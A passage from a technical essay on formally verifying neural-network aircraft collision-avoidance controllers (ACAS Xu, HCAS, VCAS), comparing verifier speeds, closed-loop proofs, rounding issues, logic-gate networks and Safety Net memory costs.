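In 2025, three of the seven tools answered every query, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). One of the three, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor and took less than two seconds on queries about property 1, which had taken Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours.

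In 2026, three of the 13 tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) answered every query, with the same totals. The table compares Reluplex with PyRAT. It matches the competition's queries to the properties by their order, which is consistent with the known outcomes.

| Property | Reluplex result, 2017 | Reluplex total time | PyRAT time per network, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 1.1–2.8 s |
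| 2 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours | usually 1–2 s, at most 25 s |
| 3 | 42 proved | 8 hours | about 1 s |
| 4 | 42 proved | 3.5 hours | about 1 s |
| 5 | proved | 5.4 hours | 3.2 s |
| 6 | proved | 50 hours | 10.3 s |
| 7 | timed out | – | 1.8 s (violated) |
| 8 | violated | 11 hours | 1.4 s (violated) |
| 9 | proved | 28 hours | 2.1 s |
| 10 | proved | 5.5 hours | 1.6 s |

Reluplex could not settle Property 7, which is that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. α,β-CROWN showed that the property is false by finding a counterexample in 0.4 seconds. Properties 3 and 4 each failed on three networks in the competition. Katz and colleagues had proved both properties on 42 of the 45 networks, so the failures must be on the three they left out.

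PyRAT's times add up to about five minutes for the whole set, excluding start-up, which took at least 7.5 seconds per query. Restarting the tool for each query would bring the total to about half an hour. Verification has gone from ten days of computing with five queries unanswered to half an hour or less with all of them answered, which is between 500 and 3,000 times faster.

Better hardware accounts for some of this. PyRAT took 10 to 27 seconds on some queries in 2025, using 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and one or two seconds on the same queries in 2026 with a graphics processor. Better bounds matter too. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits a case. It still proved 54 of the 139 true properties and found 38 of the 47 counterexamples.

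Developers have also had years to tune their tools to these queries, and the competition's organisers list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future editions. Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to leave more of its units undecided without changing its outputs. The 2025 competition included networks rewritten in this way, some of them from ACAS Xu, and the best tool solved 78 per cent of the queries. In 2026, two tools solved all of a smaller set.

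Larger networks are still slow to verify. One developer trained six image classifiers with a method that favours provable robustness, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about them. About 5 per cent were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. The ACAS Xu networks are quick to verify because they are small, with only five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. The table was divided among small networks for speed in flight, and fast verification was a side effect.

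Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 ACAS Xu results, the judges penalised three tools for incorrect answers or invalid counterexamples. One of them received 46 penalties, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Users can easily check a counterexample, but when a tool claims without proof that none exists, they have to trust it. Ladner and colleagues name requiring tools to prove such claims as a longer-term goal.

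Writing a competitive verifier also takes less effort than it used to. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second overall in 2026.

### From single outputs to whole encounters

All ten properties are open-loop, so a network that satisfied them all could still steer an aircraft into a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions, the situations where following an advisory cannot lead to a near mid-air collision.

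*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) uses Reluplex to search for advisories that a network gives outside the regions where they are safe. These regions have curved edges because an accelerating aircraft gains height with the square of time. Reluplex accepts only linear conditions, so the researchers replaced the curves with straight-line approximations. They trained networks on a simplified collision-avoidance table, and the search found thousands of unsafe advisories.

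Reluplex returns one counterexample per query, so the count does not measure what share of all situations is unsafe. It also does not isolate the faults caused by compression, because the ACAS X table had failed a similar test at billions of its combinations, and a network trained on a faulty table will tend to copy the faults. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about relying on the ten properties, which cover only the situations that someone specified. The safe regions cover every situation in the model, and checking against them exposed many more problems.

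A closed-loop proof goes further by following the encounter from start to finish. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe such a method in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It has four steps:

1. Divide all possible states of the encounter into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
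3. For each of those advisories, calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach by the next time step, given limits on how they can move.
4. Repeat from the newly reached cells. If no sequence of steps reaches a cell that contains a near mid-air collision, the system is safe within the model.

If the network advises "left" in one part of a cell and "right" in another, the analysis follows both advisories from every point in the cell, including combinations that could never occur. A proof of safety is therefore reliable within the model, but a predicted collision may be a false alarm. Smaller cells reduce false alarms but increase computing time.

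For HCAS, the simplified horizontal system, the proof covered 74 million cells and took 227 CPU hours, or about 11 milliseconds per cell. It assumed that both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. The full ACAS Xu takes both speeds as inputs, and dividing each into just ten ranges would multiply the number of cells by 100. At the same rate, the proof would take about 22,700 CPU hours, or more than two and a half years on a single processor core. An aircraft manufacturer could afford this because the work divides easily among many machines, but each further input would multiply the computing time again.

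Julian and Kochenderfer also proved a vertical system safe. For both systems, the result depended on the assumed limits on aircraft motion, and looser limits allowed encounters that might end in a collision. They could then restore the guarantee by changing the penalties that determine the advice, for example by lowering the penalty for alerts so that the system gives them more readily.

Jeannin and colleagues' comparison of the ACAS Xa lookup table with its safe regions took some 92,000 core-hours. ACAS Xa was much larger than HCAS, so the figures don't show which kind of model takes less computation to verify. They do show that a table loses much of its advantage once the question is whether its advice prevents collisions.

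### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most network verifiers model the network's arithmetic with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The program on the aircraft uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives a sum that rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1.

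A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors or software libraries may add them in different orders. The resulting differences in the scores are usually tiny, but the two best actions in ACAS Xu often have nearly equal scores. A proof that "strong left" always scores better than "clear of conflict" by a tiny margin may therefore not hold for the program that actually runs.

The verifier's own calculations can go wrong in the same way. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

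For the same reason, the competition has had trouble deciding what counts as a valid counterexample. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance for numerical error and once with a small one. The ACAS Xu scores were identical, but on one set of image-classification queries, a tool called NNV came first with 190 proofs under the strict rule. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last.

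Allowing a tolerance on inputs can change what is being verified. If a property holds for inputs up to 10 but fails at 10.00001, one tool can correctly prove it while another returns a "counterexample" just outside the permitted range. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must therefore lie exactly within the range. The organisers run it through a fixed version of a standard program and check the outputs. If the outputs break the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

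PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Its 2026 entry used a machine with a graphics processor, so some of the times in the table may be for runs without that guarantee.

A more direct approach is to verify the program itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They wrote 912 verification problems in C, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight general software verifiers on them. On average, the tools solved 11 per cent correctly and gave wrong answers on about 3 per cent. Proving properties of a network's code is still a research problem, even though proving them for the mathematical network has become routine for ACAS Xu.

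### What a developer pays for

- **Stating the properties.** People who understand collision avoidance have to write each property and decide whether a counterexample reveals a fault in the network or in the property. Faster solvers don't reduce this work.
- **Solver time.** For open-loop properties of networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, this is now a minor expense. A developer who chooses a larger network may not know in advance whether the proof will finish.
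- **Closed-loop analysis.** Besides hundreds or thousands of hours of computing, this requires a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and evidence that the model's limits are realistic.
- **Numerical soundness.** The developer has to show that rounding cannot overturn the proof, either by proving each property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error or by verifying the code. A change of processor or software library can mean repeating this work.
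- **Repeating the work after retraining.** A proof applies to one set of weights. Retraining a network to correct one bad advisory can alter its output everywhere, so every earlier proof about that network lapses. Correcting a single entry in a table leaves all the other entries unchanged, and only properties that involve the corrected entry need another check.

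## Networks built to be easier to check

A developer can change the network so that a proof takes less computation. Rounding the network's inputs leaves a finite number of cases, which a computer can try one by one. Building the network from logic gates or small truth tables turns it into a formula that standard solvers can check.

### Rounding the inputs

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) round each input to a point on a grid, as a lookup table does, before a trained network uses it to calculate scores. To check a property, a program lists every grid point that a permitted input could round to, runs the network on each one and compares the outputs with the specification. This procedure doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size or design.

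The proof applies only to the network with the rounding step in place, and rounding can itself make a property fail. Without rounding, the toy braking network with the round numbers brakes at every distance under 10 m. If the controller rounds distances to the nearest metre and speeds to the nearest metre per second, checking the 10 m rule takes 11 × 21 = 231 runs, and six of them fail. A distance of 9.7 m rounds to 10 m, where the score at low speeds is exactly zero, so the controller does not brake.

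Jia and Rinard tried the method on collision avoidance. The developers of the ACAS Xu networks could not release the original table for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated a similar one by extending HCAS to varying aircraft speeds. They trained two networks on the part of this table for one previous advisory and one time to loss of vertical separation, which has five remaining inputs and 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 grid points. They tested property 9 from the Reluplex paper, which requires "strong left" when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". Only 60 of the grid points meet the property's conditions.

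| | Small network (5 layers of 50 units) | Large network (7 layers of 100 units) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property 9 with ReluVal, an exact verifier | 0.62 s | 171 s |
| Property 9 by running its 60 grid points | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Running all 860,672 grid points | 0.38 s | 0.87 s |
| Grid points with the same best action as the table | 96.9% | 98.5% |

Running a network on every grid point gives the outputs needed to check any of its open-loop properties. The small network would take about a minute to run on all 120 million states of the original ACAS Xu table.

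Ordinary verifiers can now check property 9 on the original network in about two seconds, so speed is no longer the main advantage. A more lasting one is that the check can run the same program as the aircraft, on the same type of processor. It then accounts for every rounding error in the network's arithmetic, whereas most verifiers ignore rounding.

Rounding adds only about 2 per cent to the running time, but its effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Jia and Rinard used the table's own grid, so rounding changes nothing at the grid points. They did not measure its effect between those points, relying instead on simulations by Julian and colleagues in which a table with nearest-neighbour lookup gave effective advice. However, rounding to the table's grid would give up the smooth interpolation that may have helped the first network outperform the table. A finer grid would keep more of that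 benefit, but halving the spacing of all five inputs multiplies the number of points by about 32.

Developers can also train a network with the grouping already in place. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) uses this approach and reports no loss of performance.

A rounded network is in effect a compressed lookup table. The small network has about 10,800 parameters, or 43 KB at four bytes each, while the part of the table it replaces has 4.3 million scores, or 17 MB. The developer keeps most of the memory savings and can still check every case.

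### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extended rounding to closed-loop analysis to check whether the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. They assumed favourable conditions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. A system that is safe in real airspace should at least be safe under these conditions.

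Bak and Tran round the positions, heading and speeds of the aircraft instead of the distance and angles that the networks take as inputs. In these coordinates, one second of flight under a fixed advisory is a linear transformation, which a computer can reverse exactly. The search starts from collisions because they fill a much smaller space than all the encounters that might lead to one:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into cells. The first attempt used 4 cells for position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. With 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, this made 1,267,200 starting cells.
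2. For each cell, calculate the exact set of states one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that set, and keep the states where the output is the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to that collision. If one lies more than 60,760 ft away, where the system is not yet active, an encounter can start there and end in a collision.

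Rounding can create collisions that the original system would avoid, so when Bak and Tran find a collision, they replay it without rounding. If the replay is safe, they make the rounding finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays without rounding also ended in collisions. In one collision, the aircraft flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way.

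In a second, more worrying case, an intruder approaches a slower aircraft from behind at 1,100 ft/s. If the slower aircraft flew straight on, the two would pass more than 4,000 ft apart. The network advises it to turn right, which takes it back into the intruder's path, and the two come within about 250 ft of each other.

Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, using finer cells. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. These speeds are above an airliner's normal cruising speed, so the proof applies to few unmanned aircraft. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, their search again found a collision in the original system.

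The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s could cross the 1,000 ft width of the collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states.

Bak and Tran's backward search took 61 seconds, or at most about two CPU hours across all processors, while the HCAS proof by Julian and Kochenderfer took 227 CPU hours for smaller networks with the same fixed speeds. The HCAS proof is more general in that it applies to networks without rounding and its method can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

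Random simulation would have revealed much less about the collision risk. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same assumptions, drawing the starting positions and speeds uniformly. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch had about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in all 150 million encounters. Most of the simulated collisions involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. The aircraft meeting the intruder never flew faster than 452 ft/s in these collisions, whereas the backward search found collisions with that aircraft flying at 882 and 964 ft/s.

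### Whether compression is to blame

Bak and Tran searched for collisions only with the networks, not with the table that the networks imitate. Despite the study's title, their result therefore does not show that compression caused the collisions.

The table probably has some of the same faults. The networks learned from a table with the same range, so the table could not have advised a turn any earlier against the very fast intruder. Jeannin and colleagues had also found dangerous advice in the related ACAS Xa table. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, with sensor noise and more realistic flight paths, the final networks had about as many near mid-air collisions as the table.

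In another of Bak and Tran's cases, the networks may have caused the collision. An aircraft flying at 111 ft/s meets an intruder flying at 390 ft/s, and shortly before they collide the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. The two angles describe the same position, and a table can store the same scores for both, but nothing in the network's design forces its scores to match.

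Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where the tables advise a turn. Changes to the tables may explain part of the gap, since the networks were trained on an early prototype with 120 million states and these tables have about 450 million. Running Bak and Tran's search on the prototype table would be a direct test, which is possible because the search only needs a controller that gives one answer for each rounded state.

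### Networks made of logic gates

A logic gate network replaces the weighted sums of an ordinary neural network with operations on bits (0s and 1s). It first turns each measurement into a row of bits, each showing whether the measurement reaches a certain threshold. With thresholds of 10 m, 20 m and 30 m, for example, 25 m becomes 1, 1, 0. Each gate then takes two bits and outputs one, using one of the 16 possible logical functions of two bits, such as "and" or "or". The final layer has a group of gates for each possible answer, and the network chooses the answer whose group outputs the most 1s.

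Training normally adjusts a network in small steps, but a gate cannot change gradually from "and" to "or". During training, each gate is therefore a weighted mixture of all 16 possible functions of its two inputs, extended to accept numbers between 0 and 1. For example, "and" can become the product of the two inputs. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards each gate keeps only one function. The connections between gates are chosen at random and stay fixed.

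The finished network is a logical formula. Let *p* stand for "distance at least 10 m", *q* for "distance at least 20 m" and *r* for "closing speed at least 10 m/s". A small network for the braking rule might compute

brake = (not *p*) or (*r* and not *q*)

A SAT solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check the 10 m rule, an engineer uses it to search for a case where *p* and "brake" are both 0. Whenever *p* is 0, "not *p*" sets "brake" to 1, so no such case exists and the rule holds. The engineer also has to rule out impossible inputs, such as a distance that is at least 20 m but not at least 10 m. The gates use no decimal arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof. The search can still take exponential time, because this problem is also NP-complete.

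In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested logic gate networks on five datasets of personal records, for tasks such as predicting income or credit risk. They checked whether changing only a person's gender or ethnicity could change the network's answer when its confidence was above a given threshold. This is harder than checking a single output because the formula must contain two copies of the network, one for each version of the person.

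The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and most were about as accurate as the ordinary networks in an earlier verification study, or more accurate. On the income data, the larger networks classified about 83 per cent of cases correctly. For four of the five datasets, the solver found the lowest safe threshold for every network within the eight-hour limit. For the fifth, German Credit, it ran out of time on nearly all networks with more than 100 gates per layer.

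A network with three layers of 150 gates is tiny, so using logic gates does not guarantee a quick proof. In a separate test on the income data, solving time rose steeply with the number of output gates but only slightly with the number of gates in earlier layers. Enlarging the output layer also improved accuracy the most, so the developer has to trade accuracy against solving time.

### Networks made of small truth tables

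*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) uses larger units, each of which takes up to 16 bits and outputs one bit. During training, each unit is a small ordinary network with decimal weights. Afterwards, a program runs the unit on every possible input, at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and stores the results as a truth table. This takes less than a millisecond. A second program then simplifies the table into a short formula. In one example, a unit with four input bits and 20 weights outputs 1 only when the first three bits are 0 and the last is 1.

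The method enumerates every possible input to each unit rather than to the whole network, so it can handle images, which have far too many possible inputs for the rounding method. A SAT solver then completes the check by combining the units' formulas.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of these networks classified 98.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The solver proved that 95.1 per cent would stay correct under any small change to the pixels, taking about 0.012 seconds per picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a similar network classified only 49.2 per cent correctly, and the solver proved that 32.3 per cent would stay correct under any change within a much smaller limit.

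Benamira and colleagues also compared their approach with α,β-CROWN running on ordinary networks from the verification competition. For CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN took an average of 175 seconds and left 27 per cent of queries unanswered, while their method took 0.14 seconds on their own networks and answered every query. They acknowledge that the networks differ, so the comparison measures the benefit of choosing a network that is easier to check.

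Higher accuracy required much larger formulas. One version classified 84.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but it had 1.2 billion gates and an ordinary first layer with decimal weights. The proofs above are for much simpler networks. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, the best version reached 41.6 per cent, compared with the 70 to 75 per cent that Benamira and colleagues cite for recent networks with one-bit weights.

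### Weightless controllers

Many controllers must output a quantity, such as a steering angle, instead of choosing from a short list. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) build such controllers from small lookup tables, each with six input bits and 64 stored bits. Researchers call these networks weightless because the finished network does not multiply anything by a weight. The standard version has two layers of about 1,024 tables. The number of ones output by each part of the last layer sets the strength of one action.

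Training chooses both the table entries and the connections. A stored bit cannot change gradually, so the training program estimates the effect of a change by comparing the entries within each table. Kresse and Lampert trained controllers for five simulated walking or running robots and compared the controllers' scores with those of ordinary networks. The figures are medians over ten trained controllers.

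| Robot | Ordinary network | Weightless controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The simulated HalfCheetah robot runs more slowly with a weightless controller. Using 16,384 lookup tables per layer and finer input thresholds raised its score to about 10,300. On a small programmable chip, the standard weightless controllers calculated an action in 0.02 to 0.03 microseconds, while low-precision neural networks took between 0.2 and 243 microseconds. The study measured performance and speed but did not prove anything about safety.

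*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) added closed-loop proofs. The input thresholds divide the state space into cells, and the controller takes the same action throughout each cell. The analysis works forward from cell to cell, like Julian and Kochenderfer's HCAS proof, but it needs no network verifier to find the possible actions in each cell.

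If the analysis finds a possible collision, it looks for a safer action in the same cell, or in an earlier one if no action there can avoid the collision. It then adds a small circuit that detects the cell and corrects the output there. Unlike retraining, this leaves the actions in all other cells unchanged. The closed-loop analysis still has to resume from the first step the correction affects.

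The researchers tested this on three systems:

- **Cruise control.** All five controllers failed at first. After repair, the researchers proved that none would ever hit a car ahead travelling at constant speed. The proof covered about 96 per cent of the tested range of closing situations in which braking could still prevent a collision. Repair and proof took about 19 seconds per controller. When the researchers also supplied the exact set of states in which a collision was unavoidable, this fell to two seconds. Retraining and rechecking ReLU networks with the same information took about half an hour.
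- **Docking.** Repair and proof took between 15 and 65 minutes for each of three controllers. Before repair, one of them was safe in only 76 per cent of simulated approaches from the tested starting region. The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.
- **Driving around obstacles.** The controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the first attempt at a proof failed. A repair to 39 cells made the proof succeed, and the process took 42 seconds. The original problem may have been a rare collision or a false alarm.

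These systems have only a few state variables, and cruise control has two. The Humanoid controller has 376 inputs and a high score, but no comparable safety proof. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues say the most important remaining challenge is scaling to systems with more dimensions.

None of these studies trained a logic gate, truth-table or weightless network on the ACAS Xu tables, so they do not show how large such a network would need to be or how long a closed-loop proof would take. The exact compression by Boniol and colleagues is an alternative that needs no training. Their graph for one previous advisory has 483,638 nodes and reproduces every advisory in a table of about 90 million states. However, the graphs store only the chosen advisory, while ACAS X needs the scores of all five, which a trained network could approximate.

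## Networks paired with a table of their errors

A developer who needs exact agreement with a table can accept a network that makes mistakes, provided that a second, smaller table holds the right answer for each one. Researchers call the pair a Safety Net. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on every point of the original table's grid and compare its chosen action with the table's.
2. Wherever the two differ, store the grid point and the table's action.
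3. In operation, round each measurement to the nearest grid point and look for that point in the store. If it is there, take the stored action. Otherwise, run the network on the rounded values.

The toy braking lookup table has 15 entries, and the network with the round numbers matches 12 of them. At the other three (10 m at 0 m/s, 20 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s), the network's score is exactly zero, so it carries on where the table brakes. The Safety Net stores "brake" for those three points. A measurement of 9.7 m and 1 m/s rounds to 10 m and 0 m/s, so the controller finds the stored "brake" and applies it. With the network alone, it would have carried on.

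The network has to receive the rounded values, not the raw measurements. At 14 m and 5.1 m/s, the nearest grid point is 10 m and 10 m/s, where the table and the network both brake. Given the raw measurements, the network would not brake, and the error table would have no entry to correct it.

A less accurate network needs a larger table of errors, but the two together match the original lookup table just as closely. The combined system can still give dangerous advice if the original table does. Jeannin and colleagues found such advice in an ACAS Xa table, and a Safety Net built on that table would reproduce all of it.

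### Proving agreement over boxes

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed this design for the ACAS Xu turn tables. Its two preferred networks chose the same advisory as the tables in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of states. Those averages overstate the networks' accuracy at close range, because 95 per cent of the tables' advisories beyond 10,000 ft are "clear of conflict". The networks agreed with the tables less often below 5,000 ft, where mistakes are most dangerous and only 15 per cent of the tables' advisories are "clear of conflict".

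Damour and colleagues checked the space between grid points as well as the points themselves. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, each covering a small range of distance, bearing and relative heading, with table entries at its corners. A box passes if every advisory the network could give inside it also appears at one of its corners. If a box fails, the Safety Net stores that box's table entries and uses them instead of the network.

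The approximate verifier DeepPoly resolved the easy boxes in about 15 minutes per network. The researchers ran two exact verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, on the rest, which took 48 hours for one network and 56 for the other. The difficult boxes were mostly in regions where the system advises a turn and the scores of different advisories are close.

In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, and a network must give that advisory throughout the box to pass. In the other boxes, the corners have different advisories, and the network may give any of them. A network could therefore pass even if it advises "weak left" at a point where the nearest table entry is "strong left".

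The proof applies only when the aircraft fly at 438 and 414 ft/s and have no vertical separation. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case because slower aircraft get similar advice. Their argument doesn't cover faster aircraft, and Bak and Tran later found collisions involving intruders flying at more than 1,000 ft/s. Covering the full range of speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the rate they ran in 2021, the exact verifiers would have needed about eight months per network, though current tools are much faster.

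*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the networks in the two designs take up roughly 122 MB and 218 MB, and the stored boxes only 162 KB and 39 KB. The network figures look far too high. A network with six layers of 50 units, as in the smaller design, has about 13,300 parameters and needs 53 KB. Damour and colleagues also put the 45 earlier ACAS Xu networks at 150 MB, while Katz and colleagues report less than 3 MB for them. The 2021 design was probably much smaller than its published size.

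### Checking every grid point

Damour and colleagues did not release their code, but researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have since built open versions that store single grid points instead of boxes. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) describes a file format for the stored points and a viewer that lets engineers inspect a network's advice.

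The rules that accompany the format, DLR's *SafetyNet Manifest*, require the files to cover every permitted input, and the store must be able to determine whether to use a stored value or the network's output. If an entry were missing, the program would use the network's wrong output without warning. The networks and stores must also use the same number format, because otherwise the same grid value could differ in its last digits and the program could fail to find an entry. Standard file-checking software cannot enforce all of these rules, so a developer needs a purpose-built checker.

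The August 2026 DLR study, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applies the method to the simplified systems HCAS and VCAS. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of the time to closest approach. VCAS has nine, one for each previous advisory. The researchers trained 120 network designs five times each, varying the number and size of the layers, the type of unit and the form of the output. ReLU networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 units left the fewest errors to store for their size.

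| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Layers and units per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

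(One MiB is 1,048,576 bytes, about 5 per cent more than a megabyte.)

The researchers trained and tested each network on the same complete grid of points. The grid contains every case the network will ever receive, so the aim is to memorise it. In most machine learning, testing on the training data would be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise its examples and then fail on new ones.

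They also trained the final networks to pick the best action instead of reproducing the scores. For small VCAS networks, this cut the typical number of errors by at least a factor of ten. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they tried this on only one network design, which was meant for reproducing scores.

Across the trial runs, the median share of points that VCAS networks got wrong was 10 to 100 times lower than for HCAS, yet the final VCAS average is six times worse. A few bad networks among the nine could explain this, and redesigning them might shrink the store considerably. For HCAS, the researchers suspect that errors arise because the two angles jump between −180 and +180 degrees. Bak and Tran also blamed this jump for a collision. The researchers suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

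Lookups are fast enough for ACAS X, which issues advice once a second. On the workstation's ordinary processor, an answer took about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS. A thousand VCAS lookups would take less than a twentieth of a second on that processor, though aircraft computers are slower.

The DLR researchers describe the result as 100 per cent correct and map it to European aviation objectives for machine learning. The guarantee covers grid points, and rounding the inputs extends it to the values in between. Some gaps are wide, such as the 8,000 ft between neighbouring HCAS distances beyond 40,000 ft. The guarantee also depends on running the comparison with the same program and type of processor that the aircraft uses.

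### A fairer baseline for the savings

The two Safety Nets replace the HCAS and VCAS tables, but the DLR researchers compare their sizes with that of the much larger ACAS Xu table, which takes up at least 4 GiB. The HCAS Safety Net is about 860 times smaller than the ACAS Xu table, and the VCAS Safety Net is about 18 times smaller.

The correct table sizes can be calculated from the grids. HCAS has 40 × 53,792 = 2,151,680 points with five scores each, so at four bytes per score the full table takes up about 41 MiB. VCAS has 9 × 4,053,465 = 36,481,185 points with nine scores each, or about 1,250 MiB. Julian and Kochenderfer, who created both systems, report similar sizes of 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB for their own tables. The Safety Nets are about nine times smaller than the full score table for HCAS and about six times smaller for VCAS.

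Even that comparison unfairly favors the Safety Nets, because they return only the best action. A plain table of best actions needs one byte per grid point, or 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both tables are smaller than the published Safety Nets.

| Memory in MiB | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu table used as the baseline | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Full table of scores, 4 bytes each | 41 | 1,250 |
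| Safety Net as published | 4.76 | 222.83 |
| Safety Net with compact entries | 3.3 | 15 |
| Plain table of best actions, 1 byte each | 2.1 | 34.8 |

A plain table doesn't need to store coordinates, because an entry's position in the file identifies its grid point, but a table of errors has to record which points it contains. In the published version, each VCAS entry takes up about 280 bytes, mostly overhead from the search structure. At that size, storing errors saves memory over a plain table only if the network is wrong at fewer than one point in 280, or 0.36 per cent, and the VCAS networks are wrong at 2.23 per cent.

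The DLR researchers note that 17 bytes per entry would be enough for VCAS and 13 for HCAS. They estimate that this would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to 20 MiB. At 17 bytes each, the roughly 814,000 errors plus the networks would take about 15 MiB, less than half the size of the plain table. The HCAS networks alone are larger than the plain HCAS table, so no improvement to the error store can make the HCAS version worthwhile.

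Smaller networks might reduce the total memory needed. Julian and Kochenderfer trained HCAS networks that occupy 442 KB and choose the right advisory 97.9 per cent of the time. If they were equally accurate on the DLR grid, they would make about 45,000 errors. At 13 bytes per error, the whole Safety Net would need about 1 MiB. The published version used more memory for each error, which favoured larger networks.

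Both the plain tables and the Safety Net can be packed more tightly. Three bits are enough to distinguish five advisories and four bits to distinguish nine, which reduces the plain tables to 0.8 and 17.4 MiB. A VCAS error fits into four bytes if the entry records the number of the grid point instead of its coordinates, and the Safety Net then needs about 4.5 MiB. That is about a quarter of the size of the packed plain VCAS table, but saving 13 MiB matters little on a flight computer with 512 MB of memory, which the DLR researchers give as an example of current equipment. To save that memory, the developer has to train the networks for 269 hours and maintain a more complicated program.

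The early ACAS Xu table was too large because it stored five scores for each of its 120 million states. A table of only the best actions would need three bits per state, or 45 MB in total, which is well under the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues judged acceptable for older equipment.

### What a table of best actions leaves out

Suppose that two intruders are approaching and the advisories have these scores:

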